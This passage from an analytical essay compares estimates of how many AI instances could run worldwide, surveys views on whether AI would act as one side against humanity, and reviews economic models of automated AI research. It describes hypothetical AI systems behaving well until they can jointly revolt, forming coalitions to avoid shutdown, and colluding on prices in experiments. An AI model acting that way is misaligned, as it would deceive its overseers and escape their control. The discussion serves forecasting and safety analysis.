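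It then needed to know how many tokens make up a human working day. People seem to think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to around 240,000 tokens in eight hours:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million worker-equivalents

This treats one of GPT-5's tokens as worth one of a person's. For a better measure of output, Epoch AI used software tasks from METR. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what took a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day:

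19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million worker-equivalents
19 trillion ÷ 800,000 ≈ 24 million worker-equivalents

Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million worker-equivalents by output, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the ratio used to convert between human and machine tokens, which varies by task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would take up, so software tasks may be a poor guide to other work.

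Some earlier estimates divided computing power by that of a human brain. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 8.6 × 10^19 a day, so 10^25 operations would match only about 116,000 brains running for a day. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.

The brain method gives such a low number because it assumes that AI must compute as much as a brain to do the same work. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 could produce a human's 240,000 daily tokens with roughly 2 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^17 operations. A brain would perform 200 to 1,200 times as many operations in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same job, but for work it can complete, counting tokens is a better guide than comparing it with a brain.

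Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. Epoch AI thought this was far too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if AI could fully replace people. In AI research the same number would be enormous, because the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees combined.

Epoch AI's divisor also provides a check on Karnofsky's central assumption, that training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it. A commenter on his essay pointed out that language models usually train on most of their data only once, so the computing power used for training can generate about as much text as the model was trained on, give or take a factor of ten. If a model learned from 20 trillion tokens, generating another 20 trillion would amount to about 330,000 years of human work, at 240,000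 tokens a day and 250 working days a year. That is roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

The commenter expected developers to run out of text before computing power, so that the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the amount needed to run it would soon stop widening. Developers have since shifted more training to reinforcement learning, in which models generate much of their own training material, so the supply of text limits them less. They have also bought a lot of hardware to serve customers. An estimate based on all of a company's hardware, or all of the world's, therefore no longer depends on Karnofsky's assumption.

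### Counting workers by hours

In October 2026, Li and Bye of Epoch AI published *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, which estimates how many AI agents could run at once worldwide. An agent here means an instance, one continuously running session of a model. Li and Bye started from high-bandwidth memory, a component whose scarcity limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

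Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as about 30 million to 170 million instances of the most capable models. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an instance that never stops supplies the hours of several employees:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

The upper figure of 170 million instances is therefore equivalent, in hours worked, to about 714 million human workers. Li and Bye give a range of 140 million to 700 million workers. The lower end corresponds to about 33 million instances, which Stewart rounds down to 30 million. For comparison, the United States has about 342 million people, of whom an estimated 100 million are knowledge workers.

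The choice of model affects the estimate more than any other step. Stewart reports that the same chips could run 30 million to 60 million instances of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 1.9 billion of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Running without a break, the DeepSeek instances would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so AI would work more hours than humanity could even if all 5 billion had full-time jobs.

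The total counts hours rather than output, so an instance that works all night adds the same amount whether it succeeds or fails at its task. Comparing the 8 billion with Epoch AI's earlier 7 million also wouldn't show growth, because the earlier figure measured output at one company and the later one measures the hours that the world's new hardware could provide.

AI 2027, the scenario of very fast progress, includes a forecast of fewer but much faster copies. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the leading AI company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives 50 million worker-equivalents, or 210 million if the copies run nonstop and people work 40 hours a week.

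Those copies would use 6% of the company's computing power. Dean expected the largest companies to have 15–20% of the world's supply each, so a million copies would use about 1% of the world's supply. At that rate, all the world's hardware could run roughly 100 million copies, which is within the range Li and Bye reached by a different method. The calculation is crude, since Dean assumed specialised chips and large gains in efficiency. But it suggests that the two forecasts differ more in how much each instance will be able to do than in how many will run.

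| Estimate | Hardware counted | Instances | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | One training run, about 2036 | About 300 million | About 300 million, counting one copy as one person |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's hardware for running models | Not estimated | 7 million by output |
| Dean, 2025 | 6% of the leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 million by speed |
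| Li and Bye, 2026, most capable models | Chips made with memory shipped in 2025–2027 | About 30–170 million | 140–700 million by hours |
| Li and Bye, 2026, cheaper model | The same chips | 1.9 billion | 8 billion by hours |

### How fast the hardware is growing

Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and to reach the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold slightly more than that by then, the equivalent of about 20 million. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

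The amount added each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

Growth in raw computing power understates growth in the number of AI instances the world can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory and the connections between chips also limit how many agents a data centre can run, and raw computing power doesn't measure improvements in either.

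Ten-year extrapolations, such as the one by Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind, depend heavily on the growth rate. Growth of 2.25-fold a year multiplies computing power by about 3,300 in a decade, while 3.3-fold growth multiplies it by about 150,000. The faster trend would become unaffordable long before the decade ended, unless AI made the world much richer. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers' growth came to depend on the growth of the whole industry, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require spending to more than double every year. After seven doublings, annual spending would exceed the world's present output.

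Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half between them. Other companies ran their own models on much of the rest, and some was used to rank social media posts, generate images or support biology and robotics.

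That may change quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. The number of instances a few companies control could therefore rise faster than the number in the world.

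### What the totals leave out

These estimates don't forecast how much human work AI will replace. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers can do only what current models can do, and Epoch notes that people perform many tasks that AI fails at no matter how much computing power it uses. Tests on real jobs also show that even the best models still have large gaps in ability, which running more instances may not fill.

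Some of the hardware isn't running yet. Li and Bye count chips that the industry could produce, and warn that slow data centre construction could delay their use. By the end of 2025, the industry had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

Developers also need hardware for training and experiments, which used more than half of OpenAI's computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Dean expected the share that runs AI researchers to stay small even in a scenario where they do most of the research, because each one needs computing power for its experiments. In that forecast, the leading company uses 5–10% of its hardware to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments. Using every chip to run AI researchers would produce a larger workforce but leave no computing power for its experiments.

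Li and Bye count only hours, which can understate AI's work because a fast agent may finish several days of human work in an hour.

Demand is harder to predict. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which suggests companies would have no trouble filling new data centres. Li and Bye are less sure. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if a fifth of the new hardware earned money at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Spending would have to grow much faster than it does now, or many agents would have no work.

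Prices are likely to fall, though. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At a thirteenth of today's prices, the same agents would bring in only $200 billion to $400 billion. Customers could then afford to employ all of them, but the companies that built the data centres might not recover their costs. AI could account for a very large share of the world's working hours while earning a small share of its income.

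### Predictions about the economy, strategy and control

Under the aggregate comparison, AI's economic share should grow with the amount of hardware and be visible well before any one system can outthink everyone. Its share of working hours could pass humanity's before its share of income does, because hours need only chips and electricity, while income also depends on what customers will pay. A forecaster who accepts this view should watch chip production, the number of instances in use and the range of tasks they can finish. A new record on a test of ability would matter less, unless it meant AI could do a large new kind of work.

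A decisive strategic advantage would most likely go to whoever controls the most AI labour. A company a few weeks ahead of its rivals would gain little from the lead if they had ten times its hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But on Li and Bye's figures, the same chips can run at least thirty times as many instances of DeepSeek V4 Pro as of Claude Fable 5. If China ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and American companies ran Claude Fable 5, the stronger model, China could have more instances with a seventh of the hardware, so the number of instances alone would not show which country was ahead.

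People could willingly hand AI more work for a long time before losing control. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies create huge numbers of AI systems because the systems are profitable, and some operate robots and weapons. A few cause trouble, but most behave well until they can win together. He compares this to a revolution, where people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success. Governments might watch the number of AI systems grow for years and still have very little warning that the systems had become hostile.

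## The case that AI and humanity are not two sides

Karnofsky's comparison with a revolution assumes that AI systems would form one side and people the other. People who hold the mixed-organisation view reject that division. One reader who commented on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* expected that AI systems, corporations, states and individual people would all have some power to act. The commenter did not find this reassuring, because nobody knows how to make such a mixture serve human interests either.

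The view combines three claims: ability belongs to networks of people and tools, AI systems with rival owners do not act together, and law and ownership determine who gains from AI's work. Each could be true without the others, and the view's main proponents rely on different ones.

### Ability in networks of people and tools

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work with a Google research team on the nature of intelligence, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that human intelligence is already collective. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. To the accumulated knowledge that Grace emphasises, they add writing, law and bureaucracy, which let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. For example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole.

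They expect the next leap to come from "centaurs", combinations of people and AI agents. One person might direct many agents, or one AI system might serve many people. Corporations and states are the precedent, since they have legal standing and act in ways no single member fully controls.

As part of their evidence, they report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another, and that encouraging this debate makes the models more accurate. But no person takes part in this debate, and it happens inside one model that one company can own and copy, so the finding is just as compatible with a single dominant system. The historical argument has a similar gap. Every earlier collective consisted of people because nothing else could do the thinking, so history doesn't show that future ones will need them.

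Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a different version of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that human ability comes more from mastery of tools, including AI, than from biology. Better AI can therefore strengthen both sides in a contest between people and AI.

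They made this testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has become much better at forecasting since then, so the first prediction may fail. If it does, unaided AI will have beaten a network of people and tools at an important task. But a bank that owned the best forecasting system would still collect the profits, so the failed prediction would not settle who holds power.

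Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Running a company shows the difference. In a discussion with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan asked how an AI system that was good at running companies could give anyone an edge if every competitor could use a copy. Success in business depends on doing better than others, which a test of one system cannot measure.

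Cotra agreed that competition would raise the standard, but thought people might become chief executives in name only, forced to let AI make every decision because all their competitors were doing so. Narayanan said the world was "definitely headed" that way, but expected it to take decades and was not sure it was a safety risk. His view seems too relaxed. If a company must follow its AI's advice to survive, its human managers no longer decide much, even though it employs both people and AI. People's power in an organisation depends on whether they could overrule the AI and stay in business.

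Organisations may still slow this change. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to do it in an organisation, where knowledge is scattered, people have different authority and their interests conflict. An AI system can become more skilled at a task without getting better at doing it in an organisation, so its influence may lag well behind its test scores. The paper also finds that the ability to work within organisations does not appear to be uniquely human, so people may not keep this advantage.

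### Growth through trade

Hanson's case for the mixed-organisation view comes from economics. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the world. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written program would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, according to a definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

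Hanson thought change could be fast. He identified about four occasions when growth moved to a much faster rate: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another such transition might be due within a century, after which the economy would double every week to every month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later, slightly more cautious version, in which the economy doubles every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year.

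Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about where the growth would happen. Most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy, so growth comes from many of them in different places, and trade and copying spread the gains.

Fast growth does not necessarily produce a winner. Suppose a project starts with 0.1% of the world economy. If the project and everyone else double in size every month, it still has 0.1% a year later, although it is about 4,000 times as large. If the project doubles every two weeks and everyone else every month, it passes the rest of the world combined in about ten months. Anyone who forecasts that one project will win has to explain how it would grow faster than its suppliers, customers and rivals for that whole time.

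Yudkowsky replied, as he had about past research, that growth rates set by human brains are a poor guide to what faster minds could do. He argued that progress should speed up if minds that ran a million times faster replaced human engineers, though he did not claim to know by how much. Hanson accepted a 25–50% chance that the historical pattern would not continue. Four cases are a small sample, and Yudkowsky is right that they are weak evidence about AI's speed. But faster minds would speed up the whole economy if many companies had them, so his reply does not show that one project would keep the gains.

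For that, he relied partly on the differences in design that would keep rivals from sharing improvements. He added that an AI system that took over poorly defended computers could keep others out of them. Hanson answered that he did not see why AI should build on its own advantages any more than teams of people with tools do. The two factors do matter in principle, since many companies can use the same good design at once, but only one can control a given computer.

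### Services with different owners and tasks

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI need not be an agent. It could be many services, each with a limited task, which together could do anything people wanted, including developing new services. Each service would stay narrow because unneeded abilities cost money. For example, Drexler wrote, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route.

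Such services could also improve AI quickly without any of them rewriting itself. Some would look for new methods and others would build or test systems, as different groups of researchers do now. People would gradually move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results. The services' combined ability could exceed humanity's even if each service pursued only its own task.

Drexler thought developers could easily prevent advanced systems from colluding. They could give the systems different abilities, information and roles, and have some compete to propose solutions and others to find flaws in them. Systems with no memory of past encounters would have trouble building trust with each other.

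Language models have weakened part of this argument. Drexler notes in an update four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that a single general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and that companies adapt it to each job. He concedes that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that someone will probably build them. A language model can also play the part of an AI that plans to conquer the world if a user prompts it to.

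Drexler still described memory and communication between models as "strictly optional". They are optional, but many developers have chosen to provide both. Evans and colleagues mention OpenClaw, which people use to build agents that stay on a computer over time, and Moltbook, a social network where agents interact. Developers can still take his precautions, but someone has to pay for them and accept less useful agents.

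### Law, ownership and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument mainly on human institutions. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. Laws, customers and employers limit what an AI system may do, and the system cannot remove those limits by improving its own design. After the 2010 "flash crash" in share prices, to which automated trading was thought to have contributed, regulators introduced new curbs, including automatic halts to trading.

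They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners rearranged the buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Learning is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn safely on real roads.

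Cotra's main objection in their conversation was that cautious users determine only how late the last job is automated. A catastrophe could begin with the first reckless user, who may ignore the rules that slow down hospitals and law firms. AI companies could also use AI mostly for their own research, so outsiders would see little until the results were very powerful. AI might also do much of the reorganising itself, whereas electricity could not redesign the factories that used it.

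Even if the law keeps AI under its owners' control, power can move within an organisation. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between having the right to give an order and being able to get people to obey it. Employees often ignore or reinterpret instructions, which gives them some influence. The paper argues that AI agents have no similar tendency, so the people who design and configure them gain power. If an organisation replaces a thousand clerks with agents, a large amount of power may move from the clerks to a few engineers rather than to the AI.

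Ownership of AI mainly protects its owners. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that states and companies will have no incentive to care about ordinary people once AI does their work. Evans and colleagues want governments to have their own AI systems to check companies' systems. For example, a labour department's system could look for discrimination in a company's hiring software. This is a proposal, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as partly a prescription, so a forecaster cannot assume that governments will follow either.

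### A total that names no actor

About one person in ten is left-handed, or more than 800 million people. Together they have more workers, money and soldiers than almost any country, but nobody expects them to take over the world, because they have no leader, treasury or common plan. They work for rival companies and serve in opposing armies. Nobody controls their combined income, so it does not measure anyone's power.

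If the mixed-organisation view is right, the same is true of all AI. Suppose half of Li and Bye's 170 million instances attacked computer networks for one group of states and the other half defended networks for another. The total would still be 170 million, but much of each side's work would cancel out the other's.

A total is still useful for questions that don't depend on whether its members act together. A manufacturer can use the number of left-handed people to decide how many left-handed scissors to make, and the number of AI instances helps forecasters predict electricity demand or competition for jobs. But to forecast who will win a conflict, they have to know which instances would be on the same side.

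### What AI systems have in common

Unlike left-handed people, copies of one AI model have identical training, so they are likely to have the same tendencies and make the same mistakes. A few developers also supply most of the leading models, and a developer can change the behaviour of millions of instances with one update, which no one can do to left-handed people. This is a good reason to add up the instances that one developer controls, though it doesn't justify adding rival developers' instances to the total.

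Models from different developers can also share faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of larger and more accurate models are highly correlated even across companies. Shared faults don't amount to a common goal, but they can cause some of the same damage. O'Reilly, in a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that employers used to reject qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, while AI can do so in far greater numbers and much faster. If many employers use similar models, the same person may be rejected everywhere without any plan to exclude them. Shared faults also make it less safe to have one AI system check another, which both Drexler and Evans and colleagues propose doing.

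AI systems that are supposed to compete have also cooperated in experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for rival firms in simulated markets. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This counts against the claim that AI systems with rival owners do not act together. But the higher profits went to the simulated firms at their customers' expense, so the result also fits the claim that ownership decides who gains, and it is not evidence that AI systems would cooperate against their owners.

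Commenters on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* asked why AI systems would unite if their goals conflicted with one another as well as with people's. One reply was that they might form a coalition because each expected to benefit, as people with different goals sometimes do. Karnofsky agreed, and added that he would feel "extremely nervous" if his main reason for expecting safety were that hostile systems would fail to team up. Cotra told Narayanan that the risk of AI systems teaming up was a reason not to simply rely on some of them to restrain others.

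A coalition of this kind would need a common interest, such as avoiding shutdown, and a way for its members to trust each other. Similar training might help with both, because a system could predict a near-copy of itself better than it could predict a person. Another commenter thought that anyone building a large force of AI systems would want them to be diverse, which would make a coalition harder to form. But companies have a strong reason to run many copies of one good model, because that is cheaper than training many different ones.

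*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) disputes the mixed-organisation view on different grounds. It treats AI systems as actors in society in their own right, because they shape the choices that people and institutions face and in effect make decisions even where a person has the final say. This is a good objection to calling AI a mere tool, but millions of AI actors might still not form a single side, just as people don't in most conflicts.

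### What the view predicts

AI could do a large share of the economy's tasks while companies and states kept the income and the power to decide how to use it. A forecaster who accepts this view should therefore give little weight to AI's share of tasks as a measure of power, and look at who owns the systems and who can overrule them. People who hold the view disagree about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades, while Hanson expects the whole economy to grow at an unprecedented rate once the transition comes.

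A company or state that used AI, together with its staff, suppliers and allies, would hold any decisive strategic advantage. A lead in ability would not be enough if rivals could buy or copy the same improvements. It would be useful to compare one country and its AI with another country and its AI.

Humans could lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains this partly through "variety", roughly the number of different situations a system can produce. If AI trading made markets behave in more ways than regulators could respond to, the regulators would lose control of the markets even though no AI system had taken over. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, could also happen without AI forming a side.

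Narayanan has named several observations that would change his mind about slow adoption. One is an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Another is an AI that performs well on open-ended tasks after training mainly on games and simulations. It would also be very strong evidence, in his view, if AI companies let their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. A project that kept outgrowing the rest of the world economy would count against Hanson's view.

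The most direct evidence against the whole view would be AI systems from rival companies helping one another against both owners' instructions, or keeping money and computers that a court had ordered them to give up. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence in its favour, because if hostile systems were waiting for their chance, as in Karnofsky's scenario, the years before a revolt could look much like a world in which AI had no side.

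## Do many copies add up to more ability?

The three views first differ on the effect of running more instances. Under the aggregate comparison, a million more instances count as a million more workers. Under the per-system comparison, they add little if none of them can solve the problem. On the mixed-organisation view, the effect depends on how people have organised the instances.

AI research is the most important case, because faster research would produce better AI and allow more instances to run. Economists have also built their most detailed models of this case. Experiments on groups of AI agents and groups of people provide more direct evidence, but most of the groups have been small or badly organised.

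### Why progress rises more slowly than effort

Economists usually assume that the speed of technological progress depends on research effort raised to some power, λ:

speed of progress ∝ (research effort)^λ

The exponent λ is normally below 1, because people who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress. A separate term slows progress as technology advances and the easy ideas run out.

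This formula lets research go as fast as anyone likes, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls that implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds what amounts to a parallelisation ceiling, the largest amount of research effort that can usefully work at the same time with the tools of the day:

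useful effort = the smaller of effort available and the parallelisation ceiling

The table gives an invented example in which λ is 0.5 and the ceiling is fifty times today's effort.

| Research effort (today = 1) | Speed of progress with no ceiling | Speed with a ceiling of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7.1 |

A thousandfold rise in research effort makes progress about 32 times faster without the ceiling and about 7 times faster with it. Beyond fifty times today's effort, extra researchers have no effect until somebody raises the ceiling.

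A thousandfold rise is a realistic case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level and if it costs about as much to run as it does today. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The exponent, λ, matters as much as the ceiling. With no ceiling, a thousandfold rise would speed up progress 8 times if λ were 0.3 and 250 times if it were 0.8. History is a weak guide to which value is right, because the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow even a hundredfold.

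Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. Many experiments have steps that must be done in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work without repeating it, learn from one another's results and fit the results together. AI systems can copy knowledge directly instead of spending years teaching it, so Trammell expects automating research to cause a large one-time jump in the ceiling.

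Copies are also less useful together because they are so similar. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI teams are much less varied than human teams, though developers might eventually make them more varied.

Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and Trammell counts Anthropic's software for running teams of agents as another example. What happens after automation depends on how quickly such tools improve, and Trammell describes three cases:

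- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, forecasts that ignore it still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer to do so.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

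Trammell doesn't say which case describes AI. In the past, a shortage of researchers has probably been the tighter limit, so historical data would show little sign of a ceiling even if one were close. Researchers could look for a ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when adding agents stops helping.

### Forethought's case for acceleration

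The research organisation Forethought expects the number of copies to matter much more. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research while hardware stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software even faster.

A toy model shows when this feedback speeds up progress. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each later doubling needs more papers than the last. If the number needed triples each time, progress slows down, or "fizzles". If it rises by only 50% each time, progress speeds up, and in the model the software's efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

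The first two rows of the table follow Forethought's assumptions. The third row changes the accelerating case so that output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, and the fourth changes it so that no more than four researchers can work usefully at once.

| Months needed for each doubling of efficiency | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed triple each time | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
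| Papers needed rise by half each time | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Same, with square-root output | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Same, with a ceiling of four researchers | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

With square-root output, the acceleration disappears. With the ceiling, progress speeds up for three doublings and then slows down, and an observer who saw only those three could not tell that a ceiling was coming.

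Forethought bases its forecast on a quantity called r rather than on the toy model. This is the number of times AI software doubles in ability each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Past researchers duplicated one another's work too, so estimates of r from historical data already allow for the usual amount of duplication. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought adds improvements that this estimate leaves out, such as new abilities, and puts r for AI software at about 1 to 4. It lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers could not keep using more computing power for their experiments.

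Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, from three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the estimates come from years when research effort grew fairly steadily, so they can't show whether the same relationship would hold if effort suddenly rose a thousandfold, the case that worries Trammell.

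A thousandfold rise could matter a lot even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when full automation arrives. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought compares this very roughly with the present yearly gain from software, hardware and spending combined.

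Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the feedback to the whole economy, where discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. According to Trammell, the models that economists and AI forecasters have used all leave out the technology for running research in parallel, so the dates they predict could be too early even if the direction is right.

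### Limits from computing power

Perfectly coordinated researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking done by researchers, with today's level of each set to 1. The parameter ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both are essential, and with computing power fixed, the speed can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become.

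Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, implying top speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's. When Epoch AI raised the objection, it used a figure of −0.4 from American manufacturing, which implies a top speed of about 6 times today's.

Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while automation could change it by a factor of many thousands. Given time, industries find new ways to use plentiful labour, and fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. And better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

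A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Forethought replies that algorithms had kept improving even though the world had enough chips for far fewer such experiments than ten years earlier, because training runs had grown faster than the chip supply. This is a good argument against a strict version of the objection, but it doesn't show how far researchers can shrink their experiments before the results stop being useful.

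Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the choice of value makes little difference early on. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold, the formula implies that progress would be about 32 times as fast with ρ at 0, 10 times with ρ at −0.2 and 5 times with ρ at −0.4. At 32 times today's speed, a year's progress takes eleven days, and at 10 times it takes five weeks. Both speeds would be extraordinary, but a government would have about three times as long to react at the slower one.

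The guess rests partly on Forethought's view that a top speed below 10 is implausible. Forethought bases this view on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of what researchers could do with unlimited help. Nobody has measured the top speed. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite the limits on computing power. In a software explosion, effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware.

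Time may be a harder limit than the number of chips. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more, and they found no direct evidence on how much this would slow automated research. Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait for a result. Developers could use some efficiency gains to shorten training runs, as Forethought suggests, but that would leave less of those gains for making each model more capable.

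### When copies can do only some of the work

Forethought's acceleration model measures researchers in interchangeable units, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, as would people who hold the per-system view.

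Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. However many copies are running, the human tasks limit the total:

largest possible gain in research capacity = (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. At that value, an unlimited number of copies that can do half the tasks would multiply research capacity by about 6. Copies that can do 80% of the tasks would multiply it by about 62, and copies that can do 90% by about 370. Duplicated work further reduces the effect on progress. With λ at 0.5, a 62-fold gain in capacity makes progress about 8 times as fast.

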